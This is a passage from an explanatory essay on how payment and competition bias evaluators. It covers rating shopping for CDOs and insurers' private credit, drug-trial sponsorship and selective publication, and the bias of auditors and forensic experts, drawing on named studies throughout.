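A single agency's adjustments aren't enough to tell whether it was trying to match a rival, so Griffin, Nickerson and Tang compared Moody's with Standard & Poor's. They started with 2,790 CDOs that had AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. If issuers shopped for ratings and the agencies didn't loosen their standards, CDOs with two AAA ratings should have been safer than those with one, because some CDOs with one had presumably failed to get a second.

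Investors seem to have reasoned this way. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches that only one of the two agencies had rated. In a smaller sample with better price data, the premium was 0.04 points. At that premium, a second rating was worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal, three times its usual fee.

The CDOs with one rating were safer. Their odds of an event of default, meaning a breach of conditions in the prospectus, were about 0.37 times those of CDOs with two ratings, after allowing for the type of pool, the year of issue and the interest investors had demanded. The comparison has weaknesses, because only about 11% of the deals had a single rating, and those that Moody's rated alone fared no better in later downgrades than those it rated alongside Standard & Poor's.

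Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite, that tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded, and took this as a sign of shopping. But their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010, and their result held when they limited the sample to CDOs built from asset-backed securities, the kind Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied.

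Shopping also requires agencies to disagree, but their published ratings almost never differed. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed for 96.3% of the money involved. This agreement could be innocent if bankers shrank the AAA tranche until it satisfied the stricter agency, but then neither agency would need to go beyond its own model.

Griffin and colleagues checked this with 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates differed by an average of 30% for how likely the assets in the pool were to default, and by 57% for how correlated those defaults would be. When Moody's model allowed a AAA share 10 points larger than Standard & Poor's model did, Standard & Poor's granted a share about 7 points larger than its own model allowed. In the reverse case, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5 points.

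Standard & Poor's also tended to award less AAA than its own model allowed when Moody's model was stricter, which doesn't look like catering, because no client would have asked for it. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers designed deals to fit Moody's model and so didn't use all the AAA that Standard & Poor's model allowed. The AAA shares were in fact closer to Moody's model on average. Another possibility is that Standard & Poor's had good information outside its model that happened to agree with Moody's model.

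Later downgrades count against that second explanation. An adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 93% at Standard & Poor's and by 32% to 42% at Moody's. When Standard & Poor's had originally judged a pool to be riskier than Moody's had, it later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did. Its original assessment had apparently been informative, but the rating it sold concealed that assessment. Investors did not demand more interest on CDOs with larger adjustments, so they appear not to have corrected for the adjustments.

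### What large clients received

Rating agencies that cater to issuers should favour those that bring them the most business. Efing and Hau examined 672 mortgage-backed and other asset-backed deals, mostly European, from 1999 to 2011, covering 1,404 deal-agency pairs. For each pair, they converted the ratings of the deal's tranches into the extra interest that investors usually demanded at those ratings, and averaged it, weighting by tranche size. The mean across pairs was 0.10 percentage points. When an issuer's business with an agency was one standard deviation larger, or roughly four times as large, the extra interest implied by the agency's ratings was about 0.04 points lower, a 41% reduction.

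Issuers that bring a lot of business may be better at building safe deals, so Efing and Hau compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for instance, gave Standard & Poor's 76% more business than it gave Fitch. The comparison also controlled for late payments on the underlying loans and for insurance and other protection. The ratings advantage from bringing more business was greater for deals with many tranches, which are harder to check, and for those issued in the boom of 2004 to 2006.

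These comparisons don't show whether an issuer's business led to higher ratings or higher ratings attracted the business. An issuer might send more of its deals to the agency whose methods already suit them, and the pattern would then reflect shopping among honest agencies. The stronger effect for complex deals also fits that explanation, since honest agencies disagree most about those. The study is better evidence that issuers who gave an agency more business received higher ratings from it than that the agency deliberately favoured them.

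Some investors at least partly corrected for favours to large issuers. He, Qian and Strahan (2011) found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* that mortgage-backed securities from large issuers sold at higher yields than those from small ones. Investors could look up an issuer's size, but it was very hard for them to see when an agency had departed from its own model.

### Competition for clients

Competition also affects ratings of simpler securities, such as corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn's 2011 paper *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* found that as Fitch gained market share in corporate bonds, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose, became less closely related to bond yields, and got worse at predicting default. The paper found no support for ratings shopping as the explanation, which suggests that the two older agencies had changed their own verdicts.

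By contrast, Xia found that Standard & Poor's ratings improved when the new rival was Egan-Jones, which unhappy borrowers could not hire instead. Competition therefore seems to improve verdicts when the new evaluator can expose an error, and to worsen them when it mainly gives clients another evaluator to hire. Stock analysts are closer to the first case, since the companies they cover do not hire them.

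The same pressure exists in vehicle emissions testing, a much simpler market. In many places, private garages decide whether a car is clean enough to drive. The driver chooses the garage and wants a pass, while the harm from a dirty car falls mostly on other people. Where the state limits the price of a test and garages cannot compete by charging less, they can still attract drivers by being lenient.

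In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car inspections at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car, as one would expect if drivers were leaving strict garages for lenient ones. Newer cars in those areas could explain the higher pass rates, but wouldn't obviously explain the lost customers. A bond issuer might collect several verdicts, but a driver can get a similar effect by avoiding the strict garage the next year.

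### Private credit held by insurers

Since 2025 the argument about rating shopping has centred on private credit, mostly loans that funds and other non-bank lenders make outside public markets. Insurers have bought a great deal of this debt. Nearly half of the bonds held by US life insurers are privately placed, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*. Much of the debt carries private ratings, which the agency discloses only to the parties involved. The World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026), a strongly partisan source, reports that insurers' use of private ratings has risen tenfold since 2018.

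An insurer buying debt may welcome a rating it knows is inflated, because capital rules favour highly rated debt. Efing and Hau note that in that case concern for reputation may fail to restrain rating agencies. The risk falls on policyholders, and on the regulators who rely on the rating to judge whether the insurer is sound.

In June 2026, The Royal Gazette reported that a study had found that ratings in a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate risk (*Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*). The same month, US insurance regulators, who work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), began to question the ratings of debt that finances data centres (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). By September, the NAIC was planning closer checks on the ratings and valuation of insurers'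 $1.2 trillion of private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*).

Critics doubt that the regulators are doing enough. The NAIC defended its supervision that month in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*). In October, Moody's warned that the credit risk of rated note feeders was untested (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*). These vehicles package stakes in private-credit funds as rated debt, which reduces the capital that insurers need. Moody's also sells ratings, so it has a commercial interest in how people regard other agencies' work.

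Ratings that understate risk on average could come from shopping, from catering or from honest methods that don't suit this kind of loan. Griffin and colleagues could separate some of these explanations for CDOs because they had the agencies' assumptions and several years of downgrades. Outsiders have much less information about private ratings, and many of the loans are too recent to have been through a recession. Regulators could learn more by requiring insurers to report every rating anyone sought for a loan, including unused ones, and by producing their own ratings for a random sample of the loans.

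## How drug trial sponsors influence what is tested and what is published

Medical studies favour a company's product more often when industry pays for them. The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. It combined 75 papers that had compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on how well the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded ones would.

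Careless methods don't seem to be the reason. Cochrane found no difference between industry-funded studies and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them to the end. Industry-funded studies were 1.25 times as likely to report satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did.

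In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) argues that industry money must be biasing trial outcomes, because other funders have no reason to skew results in any consistent direction. That doesn't quite follow, because companies may fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom avoids this problem by comparing the same psychiatric drugs under different funders.

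### Why a well-run trial can still mislead

Randomisation and blinding make the comparison inside a trial fair, but they don't determine which comparison the trial makes or whether the results are published. Suppose two painkillers work equally well at full strength, and the maker of the first tests it at full strength against half a dose of the second. The first will probably relieve more pain, even if the investigators make no mistakes. A doctor who remembers only that the first drug did better will wrongly believe it is the more effective painkiller.

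Selective publication can mislead even when every trial addresses a sensible question. Suppose a drug's true benefit over placebo is 0.20 on some scale, and each trial's estimate has a standard error of 0.20. An estimate must then exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and about one trial in six will produce one that large. If journals publish only those trials, the average published benefit will be 0.50, two and a half times the true benefit, even though each article reports its trial accurately. This works in the same way as rating shopping, except that the company selects among its own trials instead of among rating agencies.

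Drug companies can do this because they usually control the trials they fund. Sismondo reports that companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most of them. About 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for a fee, rather than to independent researchers. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions*, a study of internal documents from the drug maker Mallinckrodt, reports that when the company chose among these organisations, it weighed competing bids and relevant experience, but also which connections it wanted to maintain.

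*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials of those years. Companies helped to fund 68% of them, and company analysts worked on the data in 47%. Of the trials with industry money, 89% reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. That figure doesn't measure bias, because companies tend to put promising drugs into large trials and favourable results attract citations. But outsiders could rarely check the analysis, because although the full protocol, or study plan, was available for 82% of the trials, the data were available for only 16 of the 600. Of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, only one had available data.

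### Choosing the drug, the comparator and the outcome

A sponsor first decides which drug to test. Companies prefer to test the more effective drugs, which raises the share of favourable results but doesn't mislead anyone about a particular drug.

A sponsor can favor its own drug by choosing what to compare it with. After Merck's painkiller Vioxx reached the market, the company ran a trial to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. Naproxen was known to irritate the stomach, so Vioxx could be expected to do well. Oostrom notes that Merck's chief scientist counted the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". The more serious worry about Vioxx turned out to be its effect on the heart, which the trial was not designed to settle.

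Trials that compare rival drugs are a good place to look for sponsor influence, because two drugs cannot both be better than each other. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, cite earlier research on newer antipsychotics in which head-to-head trials contradicted one another depending on which company had paid. They examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different medicine. Among the 95 trials with industry funding, the odds of results favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker had paid, and the odds of conclusions favouring it were about 35 times as high.

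Those ratios are very imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 93. The analysis adjusted for blinding and sample size, but not for which drugs were compared or at what doses. Contradictory trials may each be accurate about the doses they used and still leave a doctor unable to tell which drug to prescribe.

Sponsors also choose which patients to enroll. In 1996, a review without industry sponsorship concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial and concluded that the herb was not effective for major depression. According to Oostrom, critics replied that Pfizer had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's advocates did not expect it to help. Both conclusions could be true because they concern different patients.

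Sponsors also choose which outcomes a trial measures. Bero and colleagues found that 98% of the statin trials they examined measured only a stand-in for what patients care about, such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks or deaths. Trials without industry funding also used these measures, which make trials quicker and cheaper. But they let a company claim its drug is better without showing that it prevents more heart attacks.

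### Analysis, wording and publication

Once a trial is over, the sponsor knows which way of presenting it would look best. To find out what sponsors do with that knowledge, researchers need a record that sponsors can't edit, such as the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA receives the plans for trials before they start, and a company seeking approval must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared these files with the published articles.

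Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine show how analysis and wording can make failed trials look successful. Neither trial found a significant benefit on its main outcome, but the single article that reported them pooled their data and presented a positive result. For patients who dropped out, the planned analysis carried forward the last recorded score, whereas the article used a statistical model. The model is a respectable method, but it was not the planned primary analysis, and it made the pooled result significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results from the planned analysis, they found a benefit of 0.10 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so the drug might have had no effect. The article did report the separate failures, but not in the abstract and not until the fifth page of its results section.

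According to Sismondo, documents from a lawsuit over the antidepressant citalopram showed that Forest Laboratories employees had published conclusions about its efficacy and safety that the trial data could not support. Professional writers often help to draft trial reports, but their involvement alone is a poor warning sign of sponsor influence. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found that professional writers had worked on 28 of 54 blood-cancer trials with pharmaceutical funding and on 7 of the other 17.

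A company can also leave a trial unpublished. The FDA's files contain seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone. The two positive trials, with 877 patients in total, were published in journals, but the five negative ones, with 2,050 patients, were not. The drug's average benefit was 0.28 standard deviations in the journals, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's files. Some of the unpublished trials tested doses that the FDA did not approve, so they are less relevant to the drug as doctors now prescribe it, but a doctor would still want to know that only two of the seven trials were positive.

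Meta-analyses, which are reviews that combine many trials, can catch such omissions only if the reviewers look for missing trials. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008) examined a sample of 39 meta-analyses from 2004. Reviewers had searched for unpublished studies in 4 of the 10 with industry support, compared with 16 of the 18 with non-profit support or none. Two of the industry-supported reviews included only studies that the company supplied. Industry-supported reviews also scored much lower for overall quality. Part of that gap came from Cochrane's own reviews, which scored highly. Without them, the difference in scores was small and could have been due to chance. Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues all worked for a Cochrane centre.

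### Animal studies of statins

In animal studies of statins, industry funding was associated with smaller effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) covers 63 studies of whether statins reduce atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries. The average benefit was 0.73 standard deviations in studies with industry funding and 1.99 in those without it. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 with other funding.

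Krauth and colleagues suggest that companies gain from underestimating a drug's effect in animals, because this saves them from paying for human trials that will fail. A simpler version is that a company deciding whether to spend millions on a drug wants accurate results because it will rely on them. Neither version fits this sample very well. Simvastatin, the statin tested most often, was already on sale when most of the studies appeared, so few could have informed the decision to test it in people.

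The larger effects may instead be the exaggerated ones. Academic researchers also benefit from striking findings, and the methods were weak whoever paid. None of the 63 studies reported calculating in advance how many animals it needed. The sample is also not ideal for comparing funders, because only three studies were funded by industry alone and the studies used different drugs and species. The gap in conclusions is small enough that chance could just about explain it, but it is consistent with Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of industry-funded studies match their results less well. A conclusion's wording is easier to adjust than the data, and many readers read only the conclusion.

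### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom's study removes the effect of sponsors choosing a good drug or a weak comparator by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funding. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and funded trials against Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller, over about the next 15 years. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to settle much. If Effexor's 13 wins had fallen at random among the 17 trials, those three would have contained at most one win about 12% of the time.

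Oostrom therefore assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). For example, both the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine and others tested it against placebo. Patients counted as responding if their depression score fell by at least half. In its maker's trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% of those on placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%.

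sponsorship effect = (47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points

Subtracting the placebo result matters because patients in one trial may recover more readily than those in another whatever they take. The full analysis does the same for every pair of drugs at once:

relative efficacy = β × sponsored + constant for this drug in this pair + controls + noise

Here "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved in the trial and 0 if it wasn't. The constant accounts for anything that stays the same whenever those two drugs are compared, such as one being stronger than the other. The controls account for the rating scale and the period of publication. After these adjustments, β is the sponsorship effect, the extra efficacy a drug shows when its maker sponsors the trial.

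Oostrom estimated that sponsorship increased a drug's measured effectiveness by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial (0.35). Sponsorship also raised the chance that a drug would come out best in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

The effect was larger for pairs of drugs that only companies had tested (0.25) than for pairs with at least one unsponsored trial (0.16). This makes sense if each company's trials are biased towards its own drug, because the difference between two rivals' trials then includes both biases.

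The estimate varies somewhat with the method of analysis and the trials included. It falls to 0.14 after adjusting for the time since a drug's approval, and to 0.10 if large trials are given more weight than small ones. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which could be due to chance. The estimate also counts trials as sponsored if their only link to the drug's maker was a financial tie declared by an author. Without those trials, it is 0.15.

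*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) appears to conflict with Oostrom's finding. It gathered the antidepressant trials that Oostrom later used, and found no substantial difference between those with industry funding and those without. But few trials in its data had no industry funding. And when a trial compares two companies' drugs, knowing that industry funded it isn't enough to predict which drug will do better, so Oostrom recorded which drug's maker provided the money. Cipriani and colleagues also included much more unpublished data, which should shrink any effect of selective publication.

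They did find that the odds of a response to a drug were 1.18 times as high when it was the new treatment being tested as when it was the older comparison drug. Companies mostly sponsor trials of their drugs while the drugs are new, so the effects of novelty and sponsorship are hard to separate. Oostrom's adjustment for a drug's age suggests that novelty explains only part of the sponsorship effect.

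### How much unpublished trials explain

Even when trials compare the same two drugs, a sponsor could gain an advantage through the design of the trial or by withholding disappointing results. Oostrom tested the first possibility using recorded features of the trials, such as dose, length, number of patients, and the patients' age and severity of illness. Sponsors' trials did not noticeably favour their own drugs in these features. Design accounted for an estimated 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could matter a good deal. Trial reports also omit features that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored the patients. The 4% does not include any advantage from choosing a weak comparator, which the method deliberately excludes.

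There is stronger evidence for publication bias, the distortion that arises when favourable results are more likely to be published. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. A result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher probability of publication if the drug was sponsored. The increase for unsponsored drugs was only 3 points and could have been due to chance.

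Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the analysis, counting each once, cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. But most unpublished trials remain unknown. Oostrom had results for only 23%, or about one in four, of the 163 antidepressant trials on a public register between 2006 and 2010. The sponsorship effect falls by about half if each known unpublished trial represents four that were conducted, and by about 90% if every trial in the sample, published or not, represents four.

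| Unpublished trials included | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| Each known one, counted once | 20% |
| Each known one, counted four times | about 50% |
| Enough to make the whole sample four times as large | about 90% |

These figures assume that the missing trials resemble the 77 known ones, that the register contains every trial after 2005, and that the sample includes every registered trial that will ever be published. The first assumption is the most doubtful. The last row of the table counts each known unpublished trial 19 times and applies a ratio from 2006 to 2010 to trials from the 1980s. Some trials may also be missing because they ran out of patients or money, not because their results were disappointing. Oostrom describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, with large standard errors. Publication bias is probably the largest single cause of the sponsorship effect,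 but its exact share is unknown.

The FDA's files give a firmer figure for the published record, because nobody has to guess how many trials are missing. Turner and a different group of co-authors first used them in 2008, for 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants. About half of the trials were positive, and nearly all of those appeared as positive. Of the 37 that were not, only four appeared in a way that matched the FDA's judgement. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the files, so the journals overstated it by about a third. (These are standard deviations of patients' scores, so they can't be set directly beside Oostrom's 0.17, which uses a different scale.)

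Ioannidis (2008) asked in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* whether the drugs' effectiveness was a myth built from a thousand trials. Later evidence suggests that companies exaggerated a real effect. Cipriani and colleagues included 86 unpublished studies and still found that all 21 antidepressants they examined worked better than placebo, though mostly by modest amounts.

Published trials overstated some antidepressants' effects more than others', which makes the drugs harder to compare. Turner and colleagues found that the overstatement ranged from 0.03 for one form of paroxetine to 0.22 for mirtazapine. A doctor who subtracted the average of 0.10 from every drug's published effect would still rate mirtazapine too high and that form of paroxetine too low. The published trials were therefore better evidence that antidepressants work than of which one works best.

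The effect on patients is uncertain. Oostrom calculates that if the reported efficacy of every drug in the sample fell by the average sponsorship effect, the approval rate would drop from 77% to 70% and prescriptions might fall by 8–18%. This assumes that approvals and prescriptions respond directly to reported efficacy. But the FDA sees the unpublished trials that companies run to win approval, and doctors already partly discount sponsored research, so both declines would probably be smaller.

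### What changed after preregistration

Preregistration means publicly recording a study and its planned outcomes before it begins, so that others can see that a trial took place and what it was supposed to measure, even if its results are never published. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals made preregistration a condition of publication. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published before the change and about 0.07 in those published afterwards. The effect was also smaller among preregistered trials, although that comparison is less certain because only 12% of the sample was preregistered.

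The FDA's files also show that reporting has improved. Turner and colleagues looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 15 trials that were not positive, 7 (47%) were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgement, up from 11% for the older drugs. The journals overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs. The overstatement disappears in an analysis limited to doses that the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approves the doses that succeeded, so this restriction also removes many of the disappointing results.

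Six of the 30 trials on their list never appeared in a journal, and the list gives no registry number for any of the six. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in some form, though two appeared only in the misleading desvenlafaxine article. Registration may make a trial hard to leave unpublished, which would explain this pattern. But the trials without a number may simply be older, from a time when fewer companies registered or published their failures.

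Preregistration probably helped, but no study has isolated its effect from other changes that happened around the same time. A US law of 2007 required companies to register many trials and report their results. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also made hiding trials riskier, and some of the older antidepressants had lost their patents, which reduced what a favorable trial was worth to the maker.

Only about a quarter of preregistered trials report results, according to Oostrom, who cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law comply with it. Turner and colleagues note that the unclaimed fines had passed $5 billion by 2022. Researchers can also revise a registry entry later. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (2026) found that the latest version of a trial's planned outcomes typically dated from 40 months after the first. Readers therefore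 have to look up the first version to see what the researchers originally intended.

Journals could remove the reason to hide failures by accepting or rejecting a study before it begins, based on its question and methods. More than 300 journals offer this format, called a Registered Report, but Turner and colleagues say that the major medical journals have been slow to adopt it. A more modest reform is disclosure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that researchers state exactly what part the funder played in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

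Industry trials still get favorable results more often. In *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size* (2025), 10 of 15 industry trials had a statistically significant result, compared with 15 of 35 investigator-initiated trials. Nearly all the trials ended between 2016 and 2024, long after preregistration became normal. The sample is small enough that the gap could be due to chance. The trials also tested different treatments, so the gap may again reflect which drugs companies choose to test.

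### Trials run as marketing

Some trials, called seeding trials, exist mainly to get doctors used to prescribing a drug, and their results hardly matter to the sponsor. The company recruits many doctors, each of whom treats only a few patients, and it may choose them because they write a lot of prescriptions. The doctors are nominally evaluating the drug, but the company is also marketing it to them. Patients take on the risks of an experiment believing that they are helping science.

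Internal documents showed that the main purpose of Merck's ADVANTAGE trial, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, was to encourage doctors to prescribe Vioxx, according to Sukhun Kang's *Clinical Trials That Are Actually Marketing Ploys Targeting Doctors* (2026). Parke-Davis used its STEPS trial of Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, to promote prescriptions for conditions that regulators had not approved it for, such as bipolar disorder. Both purposes became public only because lawsuits forced the companies to release their files.

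Without access to internal files, Kang and colleagues tried to estimate how common such trials are. They screened nearly 34,400 industry-funded trials in seven areas of medicine for warning signs, such as few patients at each site and little independent oversight. They flagged 204, or 0.59%. The share ranged from 0.15% in osteoarthritis to 0.98% in rheumatoid arthritis.

The true figure could be lower, since a trial may have few patients per site because patients are hard to recruit, or higher, since the screen would miss a marketing trial that looked more conventional. The team also chose areas where earlier researchers had found seeding trials, so the rate may not hold for medicine as a whole.

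Even an accurate count of seeding trials would leave out most of the ways companies use trials for marketing. *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* lists other commercial uses, such as building relationships with influential doctors and generating publicity. A trial can serve these purposes and still answer a useful question. For example, *Promoting opioids* describes how the FDA's demand for research on managing opioid risks also fitted Mallinckrodt's marketing plans.

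Kang proposes that sponsors disclose what they pay investigators and why they chose each site. Independent committees, funded by a levy on all drug companies, would monitor the trials, and random audits would check them. The industry would still pay for the oversight, but no company could choose or reward the people who oversee its own trial.

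## How payment sways sincere experts, and what disclosure does

Rules that make companies publish failed trials, or agencies reveal every rating, stop people from hiding what they know. They do less about an expert who means to be fair but still favours whoever pays. In what is called motivated judgement, the expert interprets ambiguous evidence in favour of the conclusion she wants and believes the result is her honest opinion.

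Suppose a company wants to count a $10 million contract as this year's revenue, and the accounting rules could support either this year or next. The auditor starts from the company's proposal, so she thinks first of reasons in its favour. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, describe two ways this could bias her judgement. When she writes her report, she can more easily recall the arguments she has already considered. If she has already spoken up for the company's view, she may also find it more comfortable to believe it than to admit she said something she doubts. People seldom notice either process, which makes the bias hard to correct.

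A slight bias can matter because it adds up across judgements, while honest errors partly cancel. Suppose an audit involves ten judgement calls, and the auditor's honest errors on each are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Her total error then has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. If she also favours the client by 0.3 on every call, she biases the total by 3, which is almost as large as that standard deviation, though nobody could detect a bias of 0.3 in a single call.

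### The claim that auditors cannot be impartial

Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that auditors cannot be impartial while their clients pay them. Accounting rules leave many questions open, and auditors have reason to prefer the answers that please the client. People who want a particular answer tend to reach it without noticing their bias. Codes of ethics and threats of punishment do little, because the auditor doesn't believe she is doing anything wrong. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict has compromised them.

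It would count against the argument that payment sways sincere experts if auditors judged the same accounts alike whoever hired them, or if people dropped their bias when paid to be accurate. Evidence that better incentives make auditors' reports more truthful would also count against it. Duflo and colleagues found this in Gujarat, which suggests that at least some bias is deliberate or within the auditor's control.

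Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether it matters who hires an auditor. They gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Half read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an investor who might buy into the company. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Asking auditors to work out the right accounting before they judged the company's version made no difference.

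The auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. A single line about who had hired them still affected their answers, which suggests that the bias arises easily. The experiment supports the claim that auditors lean towards their clients, but "impossible" is too strong, because the company's auditors rejected its accounts 71% of the time.

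### Forensic experts who scored the same files

In US courts, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that in 23 Texas trials, prosecution experts scored offenders about one standard deviation higher on a psychopathy test than defence experts did. But Neal (2016) points out in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* that records of real cases cannot show what causes such a gap, because lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them, and experts may choose sides. In Neal's survey of 206 forensic psychologists, 9% would accept death-penalty work only from the defence.

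Daniel Murrie and colleagues removed this selection in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning experts to sides themselves. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk tests in exchange for later paid work. Of the 118 who attended, 108 returned to score offenders' files for about $400. A lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same files. Only four guessed that the case was made up, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

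On the psychopathy checklist, the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher than defence experts did. The gap matters because a score of 30 is the usual cutoff for psychopathy. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations across the three offenders. Among all possible pairs of one prosecution expert and one defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29%. The test's normal margin of error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs.

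Ordinary disagreement probably explains much of that 29%. If three points is about 0.7 standard deviations, scores from experts on the same side had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, and the gap between two experts' scores had a standard deviation of √2 × 4.3, or about 6.1. Assuming a normal distribution, the prosecution's expert would have scored more than six points higher in about 16% of pairs even with no loyalty to either side. Adding a three-point shift raises this to about 31%, close to the observed 29%. Loyalty therefore roughly doubled the number of large gaps in the prosecution's favour, and the experts' scores also varied much more than the test's reputation implies.

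If the true score lay halfway between the two sides' averages, each side had a bias of 1.5 points. The squared bias is 2.25 and the noise variance is about 18, so bias caused only about a ninth of the mean squared error. A judge who hears both sides can also average their scores, which cancels equal and opposite biases, but investors who rely on a company's auditor have no second auditor with the opposite bias.

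UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* notes that not every expert showed bias, and that neither experience nor specialty predicted who would. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to bias, participants usually named people unlike themselves. Experts in public service suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Both sides paid the same fee, which did not depend on the scores, but the lawyer hinted at future work, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a reposted account. The experiment therefore measures the effect of being hired by one side, but not how much of that effect came from money.

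### Whether biased experts believe their own verdicts

Murrie's experts might have known that they were doing what the lawyer wanted. Moore and colleagues tested whether people believe their own biased verdicts by running a second experiment that paid for accuracy. They divided 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. The agents first gave their clients advice that both sides could see. Each agent then privately estimated the company's value for the experimenter, and earned an extra $3 if the estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million figure from a panel of eight professors.

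A biased private estimate could not help the principal and could cost the agent money. Yet sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. The agents knew that their roles might have influenced them but greatly underestimated how much, attributing only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap to those roles.

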